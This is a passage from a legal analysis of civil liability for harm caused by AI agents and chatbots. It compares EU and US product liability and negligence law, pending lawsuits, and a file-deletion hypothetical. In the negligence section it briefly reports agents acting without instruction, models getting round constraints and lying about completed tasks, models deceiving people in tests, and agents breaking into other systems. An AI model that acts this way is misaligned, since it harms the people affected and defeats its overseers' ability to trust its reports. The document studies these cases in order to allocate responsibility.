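According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Product Liability in the Digital Age*, businesses and consumers also split in the consultation on the product rules, and 95 per cent of citizens, consumer groups and NGOs reported difficulty in claiming compensation for damage caused by complex products. In *A balancing act*, Jeanmart wrote for the insurers' trade body that consumer groups and industry had been on opposite sides for years and that "a stalemate looks likely". The EU then adopted strict liability for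 software, a tougher rule than the presumption it abandoned, so a general dislike of liability cannot explain why it adopted one and dropped the other.

| | Product liability directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier EU law | Replaced a directive from 1985 | None; it entered national fault law |
| Possible defendants | Producers and some others in the supply chain | Anyone at fault, including deployers |
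| Possible claimants | Individuals | Individuals and companies |
| Reliance on the AI Act | Little | Borrowed its definitions and duties |
| Outcome | Adopted October 2024 | Withdrawn October 2025 |

The first and fourth rows probably mattered most. Governments had nearly 40 years of experience with EU rules on defective products, but the AI Liability Directive was held up for almost two years by the AI Act, which changed a great deal in that time. France pointed out that the act now placed substantial duties on developers of general-purpose models, whom the directive's special rules did not cover.

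By then the product liability directive was nearly finished, and opponents could call the companion AI liability directive redundant. Belgium thought putting the AI rules into the product directive would have been more efficient.

The overlap was only partial. In CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), civil society groups pointed out that the product rules give an injured person no claim against a deployer, such as a bank or a public body, even though that is the obvious place to turn.

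Comparing the two proposals does not establish which difference was decisive, because they differed in several ways. It also leaves unclear what governments would have done if the product directive had failed, because that directive's success became an argument against the other proposal.

### What the lobbying records show

Voss blamed industry pressure for the withdrawal without offering direct evidence, but some exists. On 29 January 2025, the day before the Legal Affairs Committee's hearing, twelve trade associations called for the directive to be withdrawn, and the Commission announced the withdrawal 13 days later. MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025) lists the signatories, which include the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and associations for drug makers, software companies and household appliance makers.

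The associations wanted the EU to first implement and test the product directive, which governments had until 9 December 2026 to write into national law. They also cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and argued that the new rules would disrupt contracts in which businesses had already divided responsibility.

Governments had already raised objections the previous May, so the letter cannot have caused them, though it may well have helped the Commission decide. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, reports that a Commission official attributed the decision mainly to difficulties with the proposal, and that diplomats had been indifferent from the start. Freeman (2025), in *The Future of the AI Liability Directive*, noted that prominent members of Voss's own party had also spoken against the proposal. In May the Parliament's consumer committee rejected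 it by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*.

Route Fifty (2026), using CalMatters data, reported that in California Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism, and more than $3.5 million in 2025 on lobbying that included generative AI. Neither figure is broken down by bill. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in the spring of 2024, and 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to SB 1047.

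Fear of falling behind rivals was a large part of the public argument. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Pluribus News, warned that SB 1047 would have "rippling consequences inside and outside of the USA". Early in his veto message, Governor Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Developers were divided, however. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while xAI supported it and Anthropic came round to it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Businesses that only use AI can oppose a bill just as strongly when it covers them. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that a California bill on AI discrimination failed in 2024 after nearly 100 companies in many industries, including the drug maker Pfizer and the dating app Bumble, opposed it. The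 AI Liability Directive would also have covered such businesses, so it may have lost support that the product directive kept.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

The same legislator wrote both California bills, and both went to the same governor. His main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models. SB 53 is no broader, since it covers only five companies, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. His objection therefore cannot explain why he signed SB 53.

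He had also asked for rules based on evidence, and here something had changed, because his working group reported in June 2025.

Wiener had also dropped the liability provisions. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 imposed no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. Anthropic endorsed the bill, preferring its disclosure requirements to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Industry then won further concessions in the final round of bargaining, which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the independent audits. Wiener had held talks with TechNet, but his staff told the San Francisco Public Press that they could not answer questions about who had made individual edits.

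Newsom's veto message gave no sign that liability was his objection, so we can't conclude that he signed the later bill because it dropped liability. The politics had also changed. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggested that signing could help a governor who might run for president in 2028, though it also quoted an advocate who thought he needed the technology industry's money. Because so much changed in one year, comparing the two bills can't isolate the effect of any one change.

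Other states also seem to have made this bargain, trading liability for transparency duties. New York and Illinois enacted transparency duties that only the state attorney general can enforce, and Colorado's legislators dropped joint liability after companies objected. Nobody made such a trade in the EU, but transparency duties still weakened the case for liability there. Denmark told the Council that the AI Act's transparency requirements already made the victim's task easier.

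### Why bills that limit liability stall too

Industry influence alone does not explain why the proposals stalled, because bills that would protect AI companies have stalled too. These include Illinois's liability shield for catastrophic harm, California's safe harbour and the federal RISE Act. The Senate also struck out the moratorium on state AI laws. This happened despite heavy lobbying. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

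The simplest explanation is that blocking a bill is easier than passing one, whichever side the bill favors. A bill needs a majority in committee and in each chamber, and then usually a signature, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps. Illinois's shield divided developers, and the moratorium set Congress against the states. Most bills fail for more ordinary reasons. California's legislature had more than 50 AI bills before it in a single session, according to Route Fifty, and there was never enough time or support to pass them all.

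Consumer groups, developers and governments have each helped to block at least one proposal. Insurers also had a stake, since Jeanmart warned that easier claims would raise premiums and lead insurers to exclude more risks. But the EU adopted a product directive with rules on disclosing evidence despite insurers' objections. Trial lawyers have an interest in defeating liability shields, which take away their cases, but there is little evidence of what they did against these shields.

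When no bill passes, general tort law continues to apply. Developers dislike its unpredictability and victims dislike its burden of proof, but each side prefers it to the other side's bill. This may also explain why the two California bills on private claims that passed, AB 316 and SB 243, were narrow.

### Whether it was right to wait

Some opponents think delay was the right result. A statute has to define what it covers, and early definitions become outdated, as the Parliament's 2017 definition of a smart robot did. Newsom wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Czechia told the Council it could not judge whether the proposed rules were appropriate without experience of such cases, and the Netherlands suggested workshops on concrete examples before further drafting.

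Courts can decide one case at a time and do not have to define AI. In a piece for Maastricht University, Duffourc argues that judging fault depends on local legal traditions and practice. She thinks that if Europe's rules are to converge, the process may work better if it starts in national courts.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends American tort law on similar grounds, arguing that it is reasonably well suited to the unpredictable harms of everyday AI use. The paper is more sceptical of using negligence law to govern how companies develop the most powerful models, particularly when a customer's misuse harms someone else. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, which opposes the AI LEAD Act, pointed to two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides that could soon clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care.

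The reply is that courts can adapt the law only in cases that reach them. The civil society groups wrote in the April 2025 letter that proof is very difficult, if not impossible, for the large majority of people harmed by AI. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), writes that companies' control of the evidence may discourage lawsuits and lead to settlements that obscure who was responsible. She cites a 2014 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a private company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret. One of the two American lawsuits ended without a verdict when Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026.

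Czechia's lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that victims are coping. It could mean that AI rarely does harm, or that victims cannot afford to sue. According to Finland's comments, a victim there who sues the wrong company must pay that company's legal costs and cannot recover them later from the right one. If the individual who lost files worth €5,000 sued the developer and the software firm turned out to be at fault, she could easily end up owing more than she had lost.

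Supporters of transparency laws present them as a middle course. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that disclosure is "evidence-generating policy" that can guide later regulation. That argument is reasonable for catastrophic risk, which is the subject of SB 53. But the law does little for the two victims in the file-deletion case, because it does not require anyone to show them the agent's logs.

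The argument for waiting is strongest for rules about who pays, because a badly drawn category could send claims to the wrong company for years. It is much weaker for rules about evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over an agent's logs without deciding whether the agent is high-risk. Hungary's draft showed that the presumption doesn't need that category either.

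## Product liability as a substitute

When the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a companion directive on defective products was already law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (the original text, corrected in May 2026, gave 9 December). Products already on sale by then remain covered by the 1985 directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

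Claimants in the United States have no such statute, though the AI LEAD Act would create one if Congress passed it. They have instead asked courts to extend the rules that judges developed for cars and machinery to cover chatbots.

### Software as a product, and who made it

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product whether it is installed on the customer's computer or runs on the supplier's servers. That covers nearly all commercial AI agents. This explanation is in the recitals, which help courts interpret the directive's articles.

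Information is not a product under product liability law, and the EU's Court of Justice read the 1985 directive that way in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for two to five hours when it meant minutes, and a reader whose skin reacted badly could not use product liability law against the newspaper. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice can therefore argue that information caused the harm. It cannot make that argument about an agent that deletes files, because running the software causes the damage.

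The directive defines manufacturers broadly, including any company that develops a product, has one made, or sells one under its own name. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a business that puts its own brand on someone else's agent is therefore a manufacturer. A business that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, which could include a deployer that builds an agent in-house.

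| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Software firm | Manufacturer of the agent, and liable for a defective model it built in |
| Developer | Manufacturer of a component, liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective |
| Deployer | Usually not liable, unless it built the agent, put its name on it or substantially modified it |
| Importer or EU representative | Liable as well if the manufacturer is outside the EU |

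A developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the software firm's design or instructions. The two companies are likely to blame each other, but their dispute matters little to the victim, who can collect the full amount from either if both are liable. Neither a contract nor national law can limit what they owe her.

Free and open-source software is exempt only when developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A software firm that builds an open model into an agent it sells is liable for defects in the model. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives software away to attract business. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, thinks the commercial setting matters more than whether the software is free. The directive partly supports this view, because it treats free supply in the course of business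 as supply.

### When an agent is defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Expected safety is judged by what the public at large may expect, not by the victim's own expectations or the product's fitness for use. An agent that files documents in the wrong folder may be a bad purchase, but one that destroys strangers' files is plausibly unsafe, since the directive treats the destruction of private data as damage.

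Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This goes further than California's AB 316, which only stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

Makers of ordinary goods can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the goods left their hands. Software makers mostly can't, because the defence fails if the defect lies in software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and this was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If, with the software firm's consent, the developer replaces the model behind the file-tidying agent and the agent starts deleting files the next day,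 the software firm cannot avoid liability by proving that the version it first sold was safe.

Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that the agent "can make mistakes" would not shield the software firm from liability. But releasing a better version later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. This protects developers, whose products improve every few months.

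### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant bears the burden of proof, but once she has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form and to create new documents by compiling or sorting what it has. These rules have much the same limits as those in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, but they apply whether or not the system is high-risk.

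The directive requires only the defendant to disclose evidence and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. This gap matters for agents. In the file-deletion case, the deployer may hold the best record of what the agent did, but it is usually not a possible defendant. The victim would have to use national procedure to get the deployer's logs, or hope that the software firm has copies.

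A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant did not disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. A missing log counts if the law required the product to keep one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage while someone was using the product in a reasonably foreseeable way. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

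Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

A further presumption applies in complicated cases. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works to prove that she faces it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

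The victim in the missing-safeguard example could argue, as she could under the AI LEAD Act, that the defect is the agent's tendency to delete other people's files. If the agent does so in 20 of 100 runs even with the safeguard, it is arguably unsafe with or without it.

How well the presumptions work will depend on national courts. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith's survey of the 27 member states. That might be unlawful, since the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or weaker than its own. The European Justice Forum, a Brussels business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

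### The defence that nobody could have found the defect

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance.

The defence would probably fail here. A developer could argue that no test would have revealed the exact chain of steps that led to the deletion, since even developers cannot fully explain what their models do. But the defect is better described as a tendency to delete files without permission, and a company can find that tendency by running the agent many times, without understanding its cause. It is also well known in the industry by now that agents sometimes do this.

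The defence is also weaker for makers of hosted agents. The relevant knowledge includes anything that became discoverable while the manufacturer still controlled the product, and a company that can update its agent keeps control after release. The defence would be stronger for a new kind of failure that appeared in the agent's first week.

Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and may add exclusions for particular categories of product if they can justify them. Reed Smith reports that Finland has long excluded the defence altogether and will continue to, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

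### Which member states have passed the law

Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so. Twelve states had prepared drafts and seven had taken first steps, according to Reed Smith. The other five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four states. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) had presented the bill as the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. Austria was late. Januschewsky noted on 4 December that public consultation on the justice ministry's draft had closed on 12 November and that the government had not yet sent parliament a bill.

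The delay matters because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, the victim would have to ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that failed, she might claim compensation from the state for not legislating.

The start date is hard to apply to software that changes constantly. An agent released in November 2026 falls under the old rules, but a substantial modification after 8 December would bring it under the new ones. Under the recitals, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and must also create or increase a hazard. Replacing the underlying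 model might qualify, but a small fix would not.

### What the two victims would recover in the EU

Only human beings can claim under the directive, though their insurers and heirs can take over the claim. It compensates:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work
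- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

The claimant can recover the material losses that result from any of these, and non-material losses such as pain and suffering if national law allows. Privacy breaches, discrimination and pure economic loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

The person who lost personal files worth €5,000 would therefore have a good claim against the software firm. She could recover the cost of restoring them, without the €500 deductible that the old directive applied to property damage. She would have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.

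Her claim could fail if she had a free backup, because she may then have suffered no material loss. She also gets nothing for files she used even partly for work, although the directive does cover property, such as a laptop, used for both work and private life. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. That is a weak reason to deny compensation to a freelancer who loses her family photographs and invoices together.

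Under product liability law, the company can recover neither the €200,000 it spent on restoring its records nor the €3 million in lost sales. It is not a natural person, so it cannot use the presumptions or disclosure rules. Its remaining options are negligence and contract claims.

The directive does not cover lost money, even for individuals. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. If a defective agent sent a European customer's savings to the wrong account, she could not use the directive to recover them. This is a large omission because payments are one of the main things companies want agents to do.

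### The American tests

Product liability in the United States is mostly judge-made state law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that many courts follow, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if it is not reasonably safe because the maker did not give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

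For a file-tidying agent, the claimant would look for an alternative design that the firm could have used at reasonable cost. The firm could have required a person to confirm bulk deletions. Keeping deleted files in a recoverable folder for 30 days is probably a better alternative, since it costs little and works even when the person confirming is careless.

States differ on how a claimant can prove a design defect. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), she can instead show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused her injury. In the second case, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof helps people who sue AI companies there, because the companies have the test results.

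Failure-to-warn claims work poorly for third parties. The owner of the deleted files never sees the instructions that come with the agent. She would have to argue that a better warning would have led the deployer to restrict the agent's access, which is hard to prove if the deployer ignored the warnings it did get.

American courts also generally refuse to award damages in tort for pure economic loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover income they lost when a long gas leak drove residents away. Courts usually justify this rule on the ground that a single accident can cause thousands of people financial losses with no natural limit. They also think that a buyer whose product merely fails to work should rely on the sales contract.

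The rule does not bar claims for income lost because of damage to the claimant's own property. In the file-deletion case, the company's lost sales would therefore not be pure economic loss if the court regarded the deleted files as property. American judges have disagreed about whether data is tangible property, mostly in disputes over insurance policies.

| Loss | EU product directive | American product liability |
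|---|---|---|
| Individual's files, €5,000 | Covered if private and not restorable for free | Possible if the files count as property |
| Company's restoration costs, €200,000 | Not covered | Possible if the files count as property |
| Company's lost sales, €3 million | Not covered | Possible only if they follow from damage to its property |

So the company could do better in the United States than in Europe, despite the EU's more modern statute. But it would first have to convince a US court that the agent was a product.

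### *Garcia* and the chatbot cases

The best-known American ruling on that question came in a lawsuit over Character.AI's chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to them, chiefly one modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging, among other things, that the company had designed the app defectively and failed to warn of its dangers to children.

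On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about its ideas or expression. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots wrote, but the judge reasoned that alleged design faults, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, had made those conversations possible.

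The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. The judge was not prepared to accept this at that stage, though she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also let Garcia proceed with the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. For agents, this suggests that a developer could be liable for a model that another company built into its product.

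A ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide that April. They plead strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer, arguing that Adam had misused the product and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help. Misuse is a weaker defence if the company could have foreseen it, and a company could probably foresee a distressed teenager confiding in its chatbot.

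More cases have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three new suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reported on another San Francisco case, in which a disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide.

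Two further suits concern medical advice. A pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT designed the schedule their daughter followed to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

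The medical cases are harder to fit into Judge Conway's distinction. The alleged harm came from the content of particular answers, and checking users' ages would not have prevented it. The claimants will do better if they can point to a design choice, such as letting the chatbot produce a medication schedule at all.

### Product, service or speech

The epilepsy claim is that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, which makes it sound like a service. That label would make it harder for claimants to win, since strict liability normally covers only products. The Hangzhou court classified a chatbot's answers as a service, so the user had to prove fault. The American *Restatement* defines a product mainly as tangible property and excludes services, but other things can count if people distribute and use them in a similar way.

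An AI model offered through an interface has features of both a product and a service. The developer keeps the software on its own servers and charges for use, as a service provider does, but it also supplies the same model to millions of customers who cannot inspect or change it. The reasons for strict liability apply well here, because the developer can test the model once for everybody and spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. Calling an agent a product is more convincing when the agent is standard than when a consultant builds it for a single client.

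The speech argument has an older precedent in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people used an encyclopaedia to pick mushrooms and became so ill from eating them that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing a chart to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce the intended result might also be a product. A chatbot's essay resembles the encyclopaedia, but an agent's command to delete a folder is much closer to the compass because nobody reads it for its ideas.

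### One error in thousands of runs

Suppose the agent deletes the wrong files once in 5,000 runs, and otherwise works well. It isn't obvious that such an agent is defective.

A court would probably treat the agent's failure as a design defect. Courts usually apply the manufacturing defect test to a single bad unit, such as one cracked bottle in a million, but every copy of the agent is the same and has the same small chance of going wrong. The manufacturing test looks better for the victim, since the agent plainly did something its makers did not intend and she would not need to show an alternative design.

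The design test then compares the cost of a safeguard with the losses it would prevent. If a wrong deletion costs its victims $2,000 on average, an error rate of one in 5,000 means an expected loss of 40 cents per run. A confirmation prompt that takes ten seconds of a $36-an-hour employee's time costs 10 cents. If the prompt catches half the errors, it saves 20 cents, so a reasonable firm would include it. At one error in 50,000 runs, it would save only 2 cents, and the firm could reasonably leave it out. The victim would then lose unless she could identify a cheaper safeguard, such as the recoverable folder.

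She would have a stronger case under the European test. If a bottle explodes in normal use, that is an obvious malfunction, and a court must presume the bottle defective even if the factory has made millions of sound ones. By analogy, the agent's error rate would not matter to a claim by the person whose files it deleted. A manufacturer would reply that the public is not entitled to expect perfection, and that human clerks also delete the wrong files. *Boston Scientific* (2015) concerned pacemakers from groups with an abnormally high risk of failure. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could treat every device in such a group as defective without proof that the individual one was faulty. That ruling suggests comparing failure rates, so a manufacturer might rebut the presumption by proving that its agent errs less often than comparable agents or people. The words of the directive seem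 to favour the bottle analogy, but no court has had the chance to apply them to an agent.

Proof is difficult in practice under either approach. An expert would need about 15,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-5,000 error even once. The victim in the file-deletion case could not afford that for a €5,000 claim, and a few error-free runs in court would prove nothing. The software firm may have records of millions of runs and of complaints from other customers. The power to make a defendant compile such records could matter more to her than the presumptions, but she would first have to find a lawyer willing to sue without having seen them.

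## Negligence and other judge-made law as a substitute

The company that lost €3 million cannot use the EU's product liability rules, and neither victim can normally use them against the deployer. Both can still sue for negligence, which protects businesses as well as individuals and applies whether or not an agent counts as a product. American and English judges developed this law case by case, and most continental countries have comparable rules in their civil codes. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan regards ordinary negligence as the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law, and would keep it as the main rule with some reforms.

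### Whether the developer owes strangers a duty

The judge decides whether a defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. In most American states, the judge considers whether the harm was foreseeable, according to Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026). Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this stage and leave it to the jury, which weighs it when deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

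Courts that keep the foreseeability test define the harm differently. Most ask whether the claimant's particular injury was foreseeable, while a few ask only whether the conduct created a general kind of risk. The choice could decide a case about an AI agent. If an agent deleted a company's sales records because it mistook them for duplicates, nobody could have predicted that exact error. But anyone who gives software the power to delete files in a shared store can expect it to delete some of the wrong ones.

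Abungu wants American courts to use the broader description when someone injured by an agent sues its developer. He argues that developers chose to build systems they cannot fully explain or predict because such systems perform better than transparent ones, and that this choice should not let them escape liability. One objection is that any system that learns is unpredictable. Abungu replies that developers could have used simpler models such as decision trees. This reply is weak because a decision tree could not do an agent's work. But developers also chose to release agents they knew were unpredictable, which is enough to support his conclusion.

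His proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help people who lose files or money. Courts rarely impose a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's books, and a lender relied on their report and lost money. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence.

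Ramakrishnan applies this rule to a case in which a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. Even if the developer had carelessly failed to test for such behaviour, it would not be liable to the stranger in negligence. He proposes a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them.

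The closest precedent he cites is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who committed the fraud, partly because the bank knew or should have known the employee was a risk. The analogy is reasonable because developers have seen their models deceive people in tests. However, a developer that has handed its model to somebody else may not be able to watch it the way a bank can watch its staff.

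### What reasonable care requires

A jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care by weighing how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, and what precautions were available. It must judge by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. In older industries, jurors can compare the defendant with its competitors, but firms that build AI agents have had only a few years to develop common practices, and some of those may be inadequate.

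Common practice would not settle whether a firm was negligent. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a bathtub door made of ordinary glass shattered and badly cut a tenant. New York's highest court held that jurors could consider how many landlords had switched to safety glass, but had to decide for themselves whether the practice was reasonable. A software firm whose agent deletes files permanently would look careless if its competitors kept deleted files recoverable. It might be careless even if no competitor did, because the precaution costs so little.

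Ramakrishnan suggests making negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer it from a model's clear malfunction alone, without expert evidence. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. He bases the idea on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it.

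His main examples are chatbots that encourage a user's suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions. A single wrong deletion is weaker evidence of carelessness, since even the best agents may delete the wrong file once in several thousand runs. Deleting a whole store of strangers' files would be stronger evidence.

### Earlier incidents and the deployer's choices

Earlier incidents make later harm easier to foresee. Ramakrishnan mentions a February 2025 incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought $31 worth of eggs on a journalist's credit card without being told to. He also quotes a May 2026 report by the research organisation METR, in which AI companies described models that got round constraints and lied about having completed tasks. After several agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, a developer could hardly call that kind of behaviour unforeseeable. But this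 evidence doesn't help the first victim of a new kind of failure.

The claimant must also show that the harm was not too remote from the defendant's carelessness. According to Abungu, American juries generally ask whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, takes a similar view and rejects the idea that AI's opacity defeats existing tort law. A claim can still fail if the harm resulted from an unexpected chain of events, so defendants will describe the agent's steps in detail, while claimants will describe the risk in general terms.

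The software firm may argue that the deployer broke the chain of causation by giving the agent access to other people's files, but this would probably fail. Foreseeable carelessness by someone else does not normally excuse the first careless party, and software firms know that customers often give agents more access than they need. The argument would be stronger if the deployer had switched off a confirmation step against the firm's instructions, or had kept using the agent after it deleted a stranger's files.

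A developer may be further removed from the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a copy of a model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the original developer should not pay for a misdiagnosis unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but they can still make all these arguments.

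### Why vicarious liability does not fit easily

If a clerk carelessly deletes the wrong folder at work, the employer pays, even if it chose and supervised the clerk well. The same rule can't simply be applied when a business replaces the clerk with an AI agent, because an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, as the Institute for Law and AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. The law places duties on persons, and software is not a person, so an agent has no duty to breach and commits no tort that the business could be liable for under this rule.

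On this view, a business could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. Instead of proving only that a clerk was careless, a victim would have to find a careless person somewhere in the business or its supply chain.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions and imposing legal duties on them without granting them any rights. An agent that carelessly deleted a stranger's files could then commit a tort, and its principal would owe the damages.

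A simpler alternative is a legal fiction in which the court asks whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. The Institute for Law and AI prefers real duties, because agents may soon do things no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. It also points out that the fiction cannot work for a law that applies only to AI. These objections matter little in the file-deletion case, since a court can easily imagine a clerk deleting the files. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also avoids making agents legal persons, and lists factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional.

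In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) would judge what an AI agent does by an objective standard, as negligence law already does when it measures people against a reasonable person, whatever they were thinking. Where a rule requires intent or recklessness, they would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require reasonable care from the people who design and use it. They argue that when the law asks what a person really intended, it sometimes does so to protect human liberty, and that programs have no liberty to protect. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

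The essay's approach removes the problem of intent but leaves unclear whether a careful business would be liable. If the court compares the agent with a reasonable clerk, the deployer pays for a bad deletion even if it took every precaution. If the court examines the people who built and used the agent, the victim still has to find one who was careless. The essay supports both readings, but only the first would close the gap between the clerk and the agent.

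Ramakrishnan opposes making developers vicariously liable, for several reasons:

- An employer is not liable for wrongs unconnected with the job. If an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation, the victim might get nothing.
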